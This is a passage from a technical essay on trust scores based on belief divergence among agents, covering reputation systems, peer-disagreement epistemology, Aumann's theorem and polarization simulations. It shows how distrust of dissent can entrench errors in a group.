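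After 30 rounds, with β = 0.85 and ε = 0.001, the outdated specialist is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ from its projected target and about 2.9 × 10⁻³ from the critic's actual target. Kostka and Chudziak use these distances to diagnose the problem. If a specialist is far from its projected target, more discussion or better calibration may help. If it is close to the projected target but far from the actual one, the designer should give it better data or tools. This distinction is the most useful part of the scheme, since a single divergence score would not distinguish an outdated agent from a stubborn one.

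However, the critic's target moves while this happens. With the published starting values, the target probability that the technology is viable falls from 0.65 to about a third by round 30. Further rounds would take the group to 0.25 on every hypothesis, the only belief that all three specialists can represent. The up-to-date specialist would lose what it knew because the others could not represent it. Projection prevents the scheme from assigning an agent a belief it cannot represent, but the equal average still treats an agent's ignorance as evidence.

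Kostka and Chudziak also prove a convergence theorem. In the long run, each specialist's divergence from its projected target stays below a bound, and it goes to zero if the critic's target settles. The proof uses three facts: the target can move only a limited distance per round, projection never increases the distance between two beliefs, and every specialist closes at least a fraction δ of its gap each round. If the target's movement adds at most E to the divergence per round, the remaining divergence is at most E/δ.

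The bound is loose because, for the peer-review settings, the proof allows the target to move by up to 1.93 per round on a scale that ends at 2. The result is more informative when the target is settled, but it guarantees only that specialists reach the target, whether or not the target is correct.

Agents' abilities can also change during a run, for example when one gains access to a database. The follow-up, *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions* (2026), tracks which distinctions an agent gains or loses. An agent's current belief stays valid when it gains a distinction, but may become invalid when it loses one, because the agent may hold different probabilities for hypotheses it can no longer tell apart.

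### Carrying scores over from earlier rounds

If the score is based on one round, E can lose trust over a single disagreement. One remedy is a moving average, such as 80 percent of the old score plus 20 percent of the new one. If E starts at 1.0 and scores 0.07 in every round, its average falls below 0.5 in the fourth round, so A has some time to find out why they disagree.

The other common method counts good and bad experiences. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for online markets, where buyers and sellers rate each other. With r good ratings and s bad ones, the expected probability of good behaviour next time is:

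score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown rate. A newcomer starts at 0.50, and a seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 0.80. A partly satisfactory deal can add 0.5 to each count. A belief-comparison scheme could use the same formula by adding E's weight of 0.07 to r and the remaining 0.93 to s. The score would then predict how often E will agree with A.

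Old ratings lose relevance when behaviour changes, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new rating. They tested a seller that earns 25 good ratings and then only bad ones. Without forgetting, the seller's score falls below 0.50 after 26 bad ratings, but with a factor of 0.9 it does so after seven. Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.9, even a perfect record can't raise the score above 0.92, and with a factor of 0, which keeps only the latest rating, the maximum is 0.67.

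Keeping the results of past checks helps filter out errors that come and go. In the transport scheme's rough calculation for traffic in Cologne, a single check catches a misbehaving vehicle 45 percent of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 10 percent of the time. If the system excludes a vehicle only when it fails all three checks in a batch, 15 batches remove 76 percent of the misbehaving vehicles and 1.5 percent of the honest ones. The calculation treats each check as independent. Repeated checks would not help an agent like E, which would fail all three because it has a log the others lack and disagrees every time.

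Language models can judge peers directly from a history of past interactions, without a formula. Zhou and colleagues trained models to do this, and a model with 4 billion parameters then outperformed one with 30 billion that had no access to the history. The smaller model's answers improved as it got better at identifying reliable peers.

Changes in divergence over time can also inform a trust score. *RAudit* (2026), a protocol for auditing language models' reasoning, tracks whether agents' evidence overlaps more as their beliefs converge. If the JSD between their beliefs drops by more than a set amount while the overlap shrinks, the protocol flags the convergence as conformity. A scheme that rewards every agreement would raise its trust in agents that had just conformed.

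### Testing second-hand reports

Jøsang and Ismail's system also discounts each rating by the rater's own reputation, so a rater with no record has no effect. If a rater with eight good ratings and no bad ones reports seven good deals and one bad deal with a seller, the system counts them as 3.1 good and 0.4 bad. Taken alone, these would give the seller a score of 0.74, compared with 0.80 without the discount.

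This assumes that an agent that behaves well also reports honestly. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, objected that a liar can behave perfectly in everything except its reports. They worked on networks of mobile devices that forward each other's messages, and had each device keep two ratings of every other device, one for its conduct and one for its honesty as a witness. The honesty rating depends on a deviation test, which is a direct ancestor of belief-based trust. Suppose E sends A its record of how often a third device has misbehaved:

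1. A computes the misbehaviour rate that E's record implies and compares it with the rate in A's own rating of the third device.
2. If the two rates differ by at least a fixed threshold, E's record fails the test.
3. A updates E's honesty rating in either case, adding to a count of failures or of passes after fading the old counts.
4. If A already classifies E as trustworthy, it uses the record regardless of the result. Otherwise it uses only a record that passes.
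5. To use a record, A multiplies its counts by a small constant and adds them to its own.

Say A has seen the third device misbehave twice and behave correctly 18 times, while E has seen it misbehave eight times and behave correctly twice. Each count starts at 1, so A expects a misbehaviour rate of 3/22, or 0.14, and E's record implies 9/12, or 0.75. The difference of 0.61 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so E's record fails the test and A ignores it unless A trusts E. If A does trust E and weights the record by a constant of 0.1, A's estimate rises only to 0.17. The small weight also limits the damage from a false report close enough to A's estimate to pass.

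In simulations of 50 devices, the system detected misbehaving devices much faster when it used second-hand records with a constant of 0.1 than when it used direct observation alone. Mundinger and Le Boudec later analyzed such a system and found that lying affects it only beyond a critical point.

Buchegger and Le Boudec recognised that the test measures conformity. A device's true behaviour is unknown, so the test can only compare a report with what others already believe, and the first witness to any misbehaviour will deviate from those beliefs. They therefore chose not to punish devices that fail the test. A low honesty rating reduces a witness's influence, but the network keeps forwarding its messages. Designs that quarantine an agent for low belief-based trust add the penalty that Buchegger and Le Boudec left out.

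### Private and shared scores

Each device in that network keeps its ratings private and publishes only what it has observed directly. If A also passed on accusations it had heard from E, a third device could count E's evidence twice. Because ratings are private, a device that one peer distrusts can still work with others and show them that it is reliable.

Jøsang and Ismail describe the opposite arrangement, in which a central service collects all ratings and publishes one score for each participant. Newcomers can use the score at once, but a false rating now reaches everyone. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska therefore added a filter for outlying raters. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe it in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. The filter turns each rater's good and bad ratings of a seller into a beta distribution and computes the seller's overall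 score from everyone's ratings. If the overall score falls outside set limits of a rater's distribution, for example below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, the filter discards that rater's ratings as unfair.

The reference belief here is the group's, and the limits depend on how much evidence the rater has. A rater with seven good experiences and one bad one has limits of about 0.46 and 0.98. If a seller's overall score is 0.80, the filter keeps a rater whose only experience was bad, because that rater's upper limit is 0.90. It removes a rater with ten bad experiences and no good ones, whose upper limit is 0.34. Removing that rater is correct if all customers receive the same service and the rater is lying. If the seller cheats only some customers, the filter keeps the victim with one bad experience and removes the victim with ten, who has more evidence of the cheating.

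In a simulated marketplace, Zhang and colleagues compared this filter with TRAVOS, which relies on each buyer's own experience of a rater's past advice, and with their own method, which combines that experience with the rater's public record. The filter did much worse once most buyers were dishonest, and raters who submitted many ratings could distort it. But it beat TRAVOS when buyers had little experience of their own and most raters were honest, because private scores are of little use before an agent has dealt with anyone.

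The combined method performed best overall. It gives more weight to an agent's private experience as that experience becomes more reliable, and relies more on the public record until then. Its public component still evaluates raters by their consistency with the majority, so an agent depends most on the group's opinion when it is new and has little experience of its own to check that opinion against.

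## When disagreement is evidence that a peer is unreliable

Every trust score described so far depends on the inference that a peer is more likely to be unreliable if it disagrees with A than if it agrees. Bayes' rule shows when this is true.

Suppose A and a peer answer the same yes-or-no question. A thinks there is a 0.80 probability that the peer is good, meaning that it answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and a 0.20 probability that it guesses and is right half the time. A is right with probability r, and their errors are independent.

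A good peer disagrees with A when A is right and the peer is wrong, which has probability 0.1r, or when A is wrong and the peer is right, which has probability 0.9(1 − r). A guessing peer disagrees half the time, whatever r is. Bayes' rule therefore gives:

P(good | disagreement) = 0.8d / (0.8d + 0.2 × 0.5), where d = 0.1r + 0.9(1 − r)

| How often A is right | How often a good peer disagrees (d) | P(good) after a disagreement | P(good) after an agreement |
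|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 42% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Disagreement with agent A counts against a peer only if A is right more than half the time. An agent that is usually wrong should put more trust in peers that disagree with it. If A is right with probability r and the peer is right with probability a, they disagree with probability r + a(1 − 2r), which falls as the peer gets more accurate only if r is above 0.5.

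The relevant measure is A's reliability on the kind of question at hand, which may differ greatly from its overall record. The four agents without storm training in the simulated signalling storm might have been right about ordinary traffic nearly every time, but a peer that disagreed with them during the storm deserved more trust.

An agent that overestimates its own accuracy can come to distrust everyone. If A only guesses but assumes it is right 90 percent of the time, it will disagree with any peer, good or bad, on about half of the questions. Five disagreements in ten questions would lower its trust in a good peer from 0.80 to 0.22, and ten in twenty would lower it to 0.02.

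The disagreement is also evidence about the question itself. If A is right 90 percent of the time, it should be 90 percent sure of its answer before it hears from the peer but only 66 percent sure after the peer disagrees, because A is wrong in about a third of such disagreements. If a gate discards the peer's report, A stays 90 percent sure, which is overconfident.

### When agents make the same mistakes

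The calculation changes if errors are not independent. Suppose A and a good peer are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1 percent of questions and disagree on 18 percent. If half of the peer's errors coincide with A's, they disagree on only 10 percent, and one disagreement lowers the probability that the peer is good to 0.44. If nine-tenths coincide, that probability falls to 0.14.

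Agent A treats disagreement as much stronger evidence of a fault only because it assumes that good peers make the same mistakes it does. An equally accurate peer built on a different model would disagree with A more often, so A would penalize it more heavily, even though that peer is the most likely to notice A's errors.

If bad peers share A's errors, disagreement with A can be evidence that a peer is good. Suppose A is right 60 percent of the time, and bad peers are wrong whenever A is wrong and on another 10 percent of questions. Bad peers then disagree with A on 10 percent of questions, while good peers, whose errors are independent of A's, disagree on 42 percent. A single disagreement raises the probability that the peer is good from 0.80 to 0.94, even though A is right more often than not.

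Agreement misleads A in the same way. If A assumes it is right 90 percent of the time and treats a copy of itself as independent, ten agreements in a row raise its trust in the copy from 0.80 to 0.998. The copy would have agreed every time even if both were usually wrong.

### Judging peers by agreement with oneself

A therefore has to know how reliable it is itself, and it can't learn that by comparing its answers with a peer's. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes this point with two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Each starts out thinking that the other is an equally good judge. If one of them were 70 percent confident of being right in every disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements that friend would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that the other was the worse judge, even though the only evidence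 is that they disagreed. Philosophers call such reasoning bootstrapping, and Elga compares it to testing your colour vision by looking at walls and noting that each one is the colour it looks.

A trust scheme that uses A's own belief as the reference is more extreme than Elga's 70 percent. A's divergence from itself is always 0, so A's score for itself never falls, however often it disagrees with others.

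A fairer calculation would treat A's reliability as uncertain too. If A is also good with probability 0.80 and otherwise guesses, one disagreement lowers the probability of being good to 0.66 for both A and the peer. The disagreement makes it more likely that at least one of them is unreliable, but it doesn't show which. Because both start at 0.80, their probabilities would stay equal after any number of disagreements.

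Elga thinks your confidence that you are right should be whatever you would have assigned before thinking about the question, given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. This means that not everyone always deserves equal weight. If you already expected your friend to be the mistaken one in 80 percent of disagreements in hot weather, and it is hot, you should be 80 percent confident that your friend is wrong. For software agents, the relevant circumstances might include a broken sensor or a missing file. In the server example, E's sole access to the log would count in its favour.

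### Whether A may rely on its own reasoning

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, turns this idea into a principle he calls Independence: when you assess someone's opinion to decide whether to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind yours. Otherwise you could dismiss any critic by arguing that your answer is true, so the critic must be wrong.

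In his main example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. When they have disagreed before, a calculator has shown each to be right equally often, so neither should now be much more confident in one answer than in the other. But suppose the first friend had worked the sum out on paper, checked it and repeated it on a calculator. Two people who had both been that careful would almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. The first friend knows that they themselves weren't joking, drunk or pretending to check, but can't rule this out for the other friend, and may reasonably stick with $43. This argument depends on how the first friend reached the answer, so it would work just as well if the answer had been $45.

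A divergence score computed from A's own belief breaks the principle because it is based only on the difference between E's belief and A's. A could legitimately lower E's score because of E's past record, its access to data or a known fault in its sensors.

Independence alone doesn't determine how A should treat a stranger. If A had to move towards the beliefs of any agent it couldn't show to be less reliable, a stranger who disputed nearly all of A's beliefs could make A abandon them. Christensen prefers a rule under which A moves only to the extent that it has good independent reason to consider the other agent equally reliable, so a stranger would have little influence until A learned something about it.

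Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers equal weight ignores the evidence they were judging. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.20, and one peer correctly arrives at 0.20 while the other misreads the same evidence and arrives at 0.80. If they weight both opinions equally, they both move to 0.50, whatever the evidence supports. In another case, the evidence supports 0.30, but the peers misjudge it as 0.70 and 0.90 and then settle on 0.80. Kelly doubts that averaging two mistakes can make a belief reasonable. He argues that a reasonable belief depends on both the evidence and the peers' opinions, so a peer that read the evidence correctly should move less than one that didn't.

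Christensen agrees that the pair at 0.80 are being unreasonable. But he argues that they have responded correctly to one piece of evidence, each other's opinion, and still have to correct their reading of the rest.

Kelly doesn't think the correct peer can ignore the other one either. He imagines a mathematician who has found a sound proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time so that they don't influence each other. All of them mistakenly reject it. The mathematician should still become less confident, because experts' rejections are evidence of an error even when there is none. The more peers give their opinions, the more those opinions count relative to the original evidence.

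An agent that has misread the evidence doesn't know it, so it can't follow a rule that the correct agent should hold firm. But the agents can exchange the evidence and check it again, which is where Kelly's argument is useful in practice. They can't do this if they exchange only probabilities.

Kelly also challenged Elga's bootstrapping argument with a case in which repeated disagreement seems to discredit a peer. Christensen discusses a version in which a student at a seminar meets a stranger who disputes one unrelated claim after another. It seems reasonable for the student to conclude that the stranger is a poor judge.

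Christensen explains why with an example about almanacs. Suppose 99 percent of almanacs come from good publishers and get 98 percent of their claims right, while the other 1 percent come from a bad publisher and get only 1 percent right. You know that yours came from a good publisher. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one yes-or-no claim, and their errors are independent, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98 to 60 percent. The chance that the stranger has a bad almanac rises from 1 to 20 percent. After three contradictions in a row, that chance is above 99 percent, and you can trust your almanac again. This conclusion is legitimate because you had separate evidence about where your almanac came from, without which the contradictions would count equally against both.

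### How a small bias distorts trust

Agents may have to judge peers by their own reasoning because they have nothing better. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show what happens when that reasoning is slightly biased. In their model, an agent follows the news on a long series of issues and never learns the truth about any of them. It judges each source by how closely the source's reports match its own reasoning, which it believes to be unbiased. Accuracy is the correlation between a report, or the agent's reasoning, and the truth. Bias is the correlation with a political position that has nothing to do with the truth. If the agent knows its own accuracy, its trust in a source eventually settles at:

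trust = source's accuracy + (agent's bias × source's bias) / agent's accuracy

The table applies the formula to an agent with a bias of 0.1.

| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Trust if the agent's accuracy is 0.8 | Trust if the agent's accuracy is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Biased the same way as the agent | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Biased the opposite way | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

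The less accurate agent comes to trust a like-minded source more than a neutral one that is twice as accurate. Because its own reasoning is noisy, it expects only a weak correlation with even a perfect source. It therefore treats a small extra correlation as strong evidence that a source is accurate, even when a shared bias produced it.

A biased agent that is also unsure of its own accuracy may become overconfident, but never underconfident. It can't attribute the correlations it sees to its bias, so it attributes them to better reasoning. When agents in the model see all the sources instead of choosing one, their disagreements may shrink, stay the same or grow.

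Noise in an agent's reasoning does less damage than bias, because over many issues an agent with inaccurate but unbiased reasoning still learns exactly how accurate each source is. Gentzkow and colleagues also show that an agent with no source of information it considers unbiased would never learn which sources to trust. In a group of AI agents, the danger is that an agent judging its peers has the same bias as some of them, perhaps because they learned from the same data.

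### When rational agents must agree

Agents with different evidence can disagree without either having made a mistake. But in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

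Suppose A and E both start with a probability of 0.20 that an intruder is in the server. Ordinary-looking traffic lowers A's belief to 0.10, and the log raises E's to 0.90. Their beliefs are now 0.531 bits apart, though both have reasoned correctly. Since A knows that E also started at 0.20, it can work out that E saw something 36 times as likely with an intruder as without one. E can likewise work out that A's evidence is less than half as likely with an intruder as without one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether there is an intruder, both agents reach 0.80 when they combine them.

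Elga recommends the same treatment for an adviser whose judgement you fully trust but who lacks some of your information. A should adopt the belief E would have if E also knew A's traffic data. Cutting E's weight because of the 0.531 bits would have kept A far below 0.80.

Disagreement that remains after agents talk doesn't prove that one of them is faulty. The theorem requires them to keep exchanging reports until their beliefs stop changing, because each report may change the other agent's belief, and that change is new information. The proof also assumes it is common knowledge that the agents share a prior, update by Bayes' rule and learn only true things. If disagreement persists, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which condition or which agent.

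In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calls a common prior a very strong assumption that is unlikely to hold even between two people. Nayebi cites a result by Aaronson showing that two agents with a common prior can come close to agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how many possible states of the world there are. Agreeing within 0.1 with 90 percent probability takes on the order of 1,000 messages. In Nayebi's protocol for agents without a common prior, the bound on messages grows in proportion to the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts already allow about a million states, so agents with different priors may stop talking long before they agree.

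### Harmless causes of divergence

Two agents with different priors can keep disagreeing even when they see the same data and interpret it identically. Suppose one agent initially assigns a probability of 0.10 to an intruder being present and the other assigns 0.50. Both then see evidence that is nine times as likely with an intruder as without one, and they update to 0.50 and 0.90. Their divergence is 0.147 bits both before and after, although both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

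Knowledge cutoffs have a similar effect. An older model may miss a recently reported flaw in a program but be just as good on questions that recent events don't affect, so A shouldn't trust it less on everything.

*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) limits trust to particular subjects. In its example, a doctor diagnoses a patient's throat infection and mentions that the jewel in the patient's necklace isn't a diamond. The model records which possibilities the patient trusts the doctor to tell apart, so the patient accepts the diagnosis and ignores the remark about the jewel. By the same logic, disagreeing with the doctor about the jewel is no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

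Agents' beliefs can drift apart during gaps in communication, even if none of them makes an error. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) simulates teams of two or three robots looking for a target on a grid. Each robot updates a map of probabilities from its own sensor, which misses a target 20 percent of the time and falsely reports one 10 percent of the time. The robots can communicate only at random moments, on average once every 5 to 200 steps.

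Suppose two of these robots give a cell a 0.10 chance of containing the target, and each checks it once during a blackout. If one sensor reports a target and the other doesn't, the first robot's estimate rises to 0.47 and the second's falls to 0.02. Both sensors are working as designed, and both robots have updated correctly. Over a long blackout they also visit different cells, so their maps can diverge much further.

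Abdelnaby and Leahy found that trusting shared beliefs less after a longer blackout worked worse than simply averaging the robots' maps. They derived a discount from the sensors' error rates. For two robots, this discount falls to about 0.32 after 10 steps and 0.10 after 20. When they used it to pull the merged map back towards an earlier belief, the average probability on the target's true location was 0.021 in one version and 0.033 in another, compared with 0.189 for simple averaging. The discount failed because it depended only on time, so it weakened correct beliefs as much as false ones.

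Some divergence may be useful, because robots that merge their maps too early all search the same places. Plain averaging scored slightly higher when the robots met less often (0.200 with about 200 steps between contacts, 0.179 with about 5). The best method, which scored 0.300, delayed merging until the robots were fairly sure where the target was, but most of that gain came from also changing how they chose where to go next. Delayed merging alone scored 0.225. This was not significantly better than the 0.218 scored by a method that merged at every contact and gave more weight to robots that had visited a cell more often.

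### When divergence is informative

Disagreement is most useful when A and a peer have answered many separate questions from the same evidence, and A knows its own accuracy from some other source, such as earlier questions whose answers it later learned. A can then compare the actual number of disagreements with the expected number. If A is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, a good peer should disagree on about 4 questions out of 20 and a guessing peer on about 10. A rule that flags any peer with at least 7 disagreements would catch 94 percent of guessing peers and wrongly flag 5 percent of good ones.

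If A were right only 60 percent of the time, the same rule would still flag 94 percent of guessing peers, but also 80 percent of good ones. A would need far more questions to tell them apart. The questions must also be independent, because 20 questions that all depend on the same log provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than 20.

Before counting a disagreement against a peer, A should rule out the harmless causes by exchanging evidence with the peer or predicting what the peer should believe. In the server example, A has only one question on which to judge E, so the 0.531 bits are a good reason to ask E for its evidence before changing E's score.

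## How distrust of dissent splits groups and preserves error

Asking E for its evidence helps only if A believes the log E sends. If A distrusts E enough to doubt the log, reading it won't bring their beliefs closer, and the continuing disagreement gives A a reason to lower E's score again. Over many rounds, this can split a group into camps that no longer learn from each other, even if every agent is honest and all the evidence is genuine.

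Most research on the loop uses simulations and aims to explain disputes between people. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts from a dispute about Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some patients still have symptoms after a short course of antibiotics. Most doctors attribute these symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses, but some think the infection can survive the treatment and prescribe much longer courses. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies. But the majority regards the dissenters as quacks, and the dissenters suspect the majority of serving industry, so neither side gives much weight to the other's evidence.

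### A model in which everyone shares good data

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a group of agents repeatedly chooses between two options, such as an established treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the established treatment works half the time. The new one works either slightly more or slightly less often, and in fact it works more often. Each agent starts with a random belief, which is its probability that the new treatment is better. A round has three steps:

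1. Agents with a belief of at least 0.5 try the new treatment a fixed number of times. The others use the established one, which teaches nobody anything because its success rate is already known.
2. Every agent sees everyone's results.
3. Each agent updates its belief, fully trusting its own results and discounting those of peers whose beliefs differ from its own.

Without the discount, the group always ends up agreeing, usually on the truth. It can also settle on the wrong answer, because agents stop testing the new treatment once all their beliefs have fallen below 0.5.

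For the discount, the agents use Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to evidence that may not be real. Let H be the hypothesis that the new treatment is better and E the evidence a peer reports (not the agent E in the server example). If the receiver thinks the evidence is real with probability c, then:

new belief in H = P(H | E) · c + P(H | not E) · (1 − c)

The value of c depends on how far apart the two agents are:

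c = max(1 − d · m · (1 − P(E)), 0)

Here d is the difference between their beliefs, measured as total variation distance. P(E) is the probability the receiver gave to that result before hearing the report, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with d. The table shows c for P(E) = 0.75 and m = 2.

| Distance d | c | Effect on the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Accepts the evidence fully |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | Discounts it |
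| 0.50 | 0.75 | Ignores it |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | Moves the opposite way |
| 1 | 0.50 | Moves further the opposite way |

At a distance of 0.50, c equals P(E), so the report doesn't change the receiver's beliefs. Beyond that distance, the receiver considers the result less likely because this peer reported it, which O'Connor and Weatherall call anti-updating. They also simulate a milder version in which c never falls below P(E), so agents ignore distant peers but don't move away from them.

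In both versions, an agent starts to ignore a peer when their beliefs are 1/m apart. A and E are 0.80 apart in the server example, so A would ignore the log itself if m were 1.25 or more.

### How a temporary gap becomes permanent

Suppose two agents have beliefs of 0.60 and 0.30 that the new treatment is better, with m = 2. The treatment works 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. The first agent tries it ten times and sees seven successes. In O'Connor and Weatherall's calculation, its belief rises to 0.88 and the other agent's rises to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will discount the first agent's next results more heavily.

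A slightly more sceptical agent can get stuck after one round. If the second agent starts at 0.20 and fully trusts the seven successes, it moves to 0.56 and begins testing the new treatment itself. With the discount, it moves only to 0.27, which leaves a gap of 0.61 between its belief and its peer's. That gap exceeds the cut-off of 0.50, so in the milder version the agent ignores all further results for as long as its peer's belief stays above 0.77.

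O'Connor and Weatherall count a split as stable when every agent is either convinced (a belief above 0.99) or sceptical (a belief of at most 0.5), and the sceptics are too far in belief from all the convinced agents to learn from them. The sceptics can't correct themselves, because they have stopped trying the new treatment and ignore the only agents still producing useful evidence about it.

The simulations covered groups of 2 to 20 agents, 1 to 100 trials per round, success rates for the new treatment from 0.501 to 0.8, and values of m from 0 to 3, with 1,000 runs for each combination. In the milder version, the agents all agreed on the truth in 40 percent of all runs, all agreed on the wrong answer in 10 percent, and split in 50 percent. These percentages depend on which settings the simulations included, and a run counts as a split even if only one agent holds out.

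As distrust (m) rose, more groups split and a larger share of agents ended up with the false belief. Splits were rarer when the new treatment was much better, but with enough distrust nearly every group split. Anti-updating drove the sceptics' beliefs below 0.01 and usually left more agents wrong than ignoring distrusted evidence did.

A stable split requires m above 1. At m = 1.1, for example, an agent with a belief of 0.04 ignores one with a belief of 0.99. At m = 1, every group eventually agreed, but agreement took two to three times as long on average as it did without distrust.

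### Distrust spreads to unrelated questions

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor extended the model to several questions and ran each setting 1,024 times. An agent now judges a peer by the straight-line distance between their beliefs on all the questions. If A and E disagree about the server but agree exactly about whether a backup is intact, they are still 0.80 apart, so with m = 2, A would ignore E's evidence about the backup as well as the server.

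In one set of simulations, half the agents were certain of the right answer to an old question and half were certain of the wrong one. All of them started with random beliefs about a new, unrelated question. Because agents from opposite camps are always at least 1 apart, m = 1 stops the camps from learning from each other at all, even though it can't permanently split a group over a single question.

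When these groups split over the new question, agents' answers to the two questions were more strongly correlated than if they had judged trust separately for each question. Chance determined which camp got the new question right. The correlation weakened when m rose above 1, because groups then split into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

Agents that started undecided on both questions also formed such camps, as did agents with three questions to settle. In all these simulations, true beliefs generally became rarer as distrust increased, mainly because the share of agents with the false belief grew towards half in divided groups. Groups did not agree on a false answer much more often.

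A multi-agent system with a single trust score per peer could have the same problem, because a dispute about one server would affect how agents treat evidence about everything else. Limiting trust to particular subjects, as Hunter does, would prevent this. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest another rule, in which agents measure distance only on the question where they agree most. Adding questions could then increase an agent's influence on a peer but never reduce it.

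### Splits from averaging alone

Groups can also split when agents do nothing but average their opinions. In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, it adopts the average of its own opinion and all others within a fixed distance of it. This rule is a divergence gate that uses the agent's own belief as the reference.

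With the same 625 random starting opinions, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced agreement. Hegselmann and Krause repeated the simulation 50 times at each of 40 thresholds and found the same general progression from many opinions to two camps to agreement.

A group can split even if every agent starts out listening to its nearest neighbours. Suppose six agents hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the threshold is 0.2. The agents at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards. Opinions then cluster on each side of the centre, and the clusters pull the two middle agents apart. After five rounds those two are 0.24 apart and stop listening to each other. The group settles into two camps, at 0.33 and 0.67, and under this rule a split is permanent.

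Evidence helps if every agent keeps receiving it. In a later version of the model, some agents are also pulled part of the way towards the truth in each round, as if they had their own source of evidence. *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) summarises the results. If all agents are pulled this way, they all reach the truth, but if only some are, others can remain cut off from the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall's sceptics lose their own source of evidence when they stop testing the new treatment. Giving each agent a source of evidence that it keeps consulting, whatever it currently believes, would therefore remove one cause of lasting error.

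Camps can form without a fixed cut-off. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), agents on a simulated social network choose whose posts to read. They expect better information from peers they agree with, so they read those peers more often and form echo chambers. A system that lets agents choose whom to consult could create the same pattern without blocking any messages.

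### When distrust reverses a message

Hegselmann and Krause's agents have no estimate of how reliable a peer is. Laputa, a simulation program that Angere and Olsson developed, adds one. Its agents send each other "yes" or "no" messages about a single claim, and each agent updates both its belief and its trust in the sender. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013), an agent with belief P that hears "yes" from a peer it expects to be right with probability t moves to:

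new belief = t · P / [t · P + (1 − t) · (1 − P)]

If an agent's trust t in a sender is below 0.5, it treats the sender's message as evidence for the opposite. If its belief P is 0.70 and t is 0.38, hearing "yes" lowers P to 0.59, while hearing "no" would raise it to 0.79. The agent also trusts the sender more after an expected message and less after a surprising one.

Olsson follows two honest agents that both lean towards "yes" but start with an expected trust of 0.38 in each other. Both argue for "yes", and each takes the other's argument as evidence for "no". One agent's confidence in "yes" falls so far that it starts arguing for "no", which the other takes as further support for "yes". They end up certain of opposite answers, and each trusts the other less than at the start.

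Mutual trust can also preserve error. Olsson simulated 1,000 groups that leaned slightly towards "yes" and whose members generally trusted each other. No agent gathered evidence from outside the group, but after ten rounds nearly every agent was certain of "yes". The formulas treat both answers alike, so groups that lean towards the wrong answer become equally certain of it. Olsson interprets each message as a new argument, which makes some increase in confidence reasonable, but if agents only repeated their conclusions, they would be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

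Freezing the trust scores doesn't stop groups from splitting. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, found that groups simulated in Laputa split under a broad range of conditions. According to Olsson's reply, *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (2020), all 285 kinds of group in that study split to some degree, most of them completely, and switching off trust updates only slowed the process. Agents that start out distrusting a source keep treating its messages as evidence for the opposite, even if their trust in it never changes.

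Pallavicini and her colleagues think the agents split because they don't treat disagreement as a reason to doubt their own ability to investigate. Olsson objects that groups also split when no agent investigates anything, so making agents trust their own investigations less can't fully prevent splits. The objection doesn't rule out a broader form of self-doubt, in which disagreement makes an agent less sure of its current belief, however it formed that belief.

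Olsson also argues that a group's average belief can improve even as the group splits. In one example, two agents give a true claim probabilities of 0.75 and 0.10 and then repeatedly hear from the same source that it is true. Their probabilities move to nearly 1 and nearly 0, which raises the average from 0.425 to about 0.50. But the second agent is now almost certain that the claim is false. The pair's average Brier score, which penalises large errors more heavily, worsens from 0.44 to about 0.50.

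### An early lead that disappears

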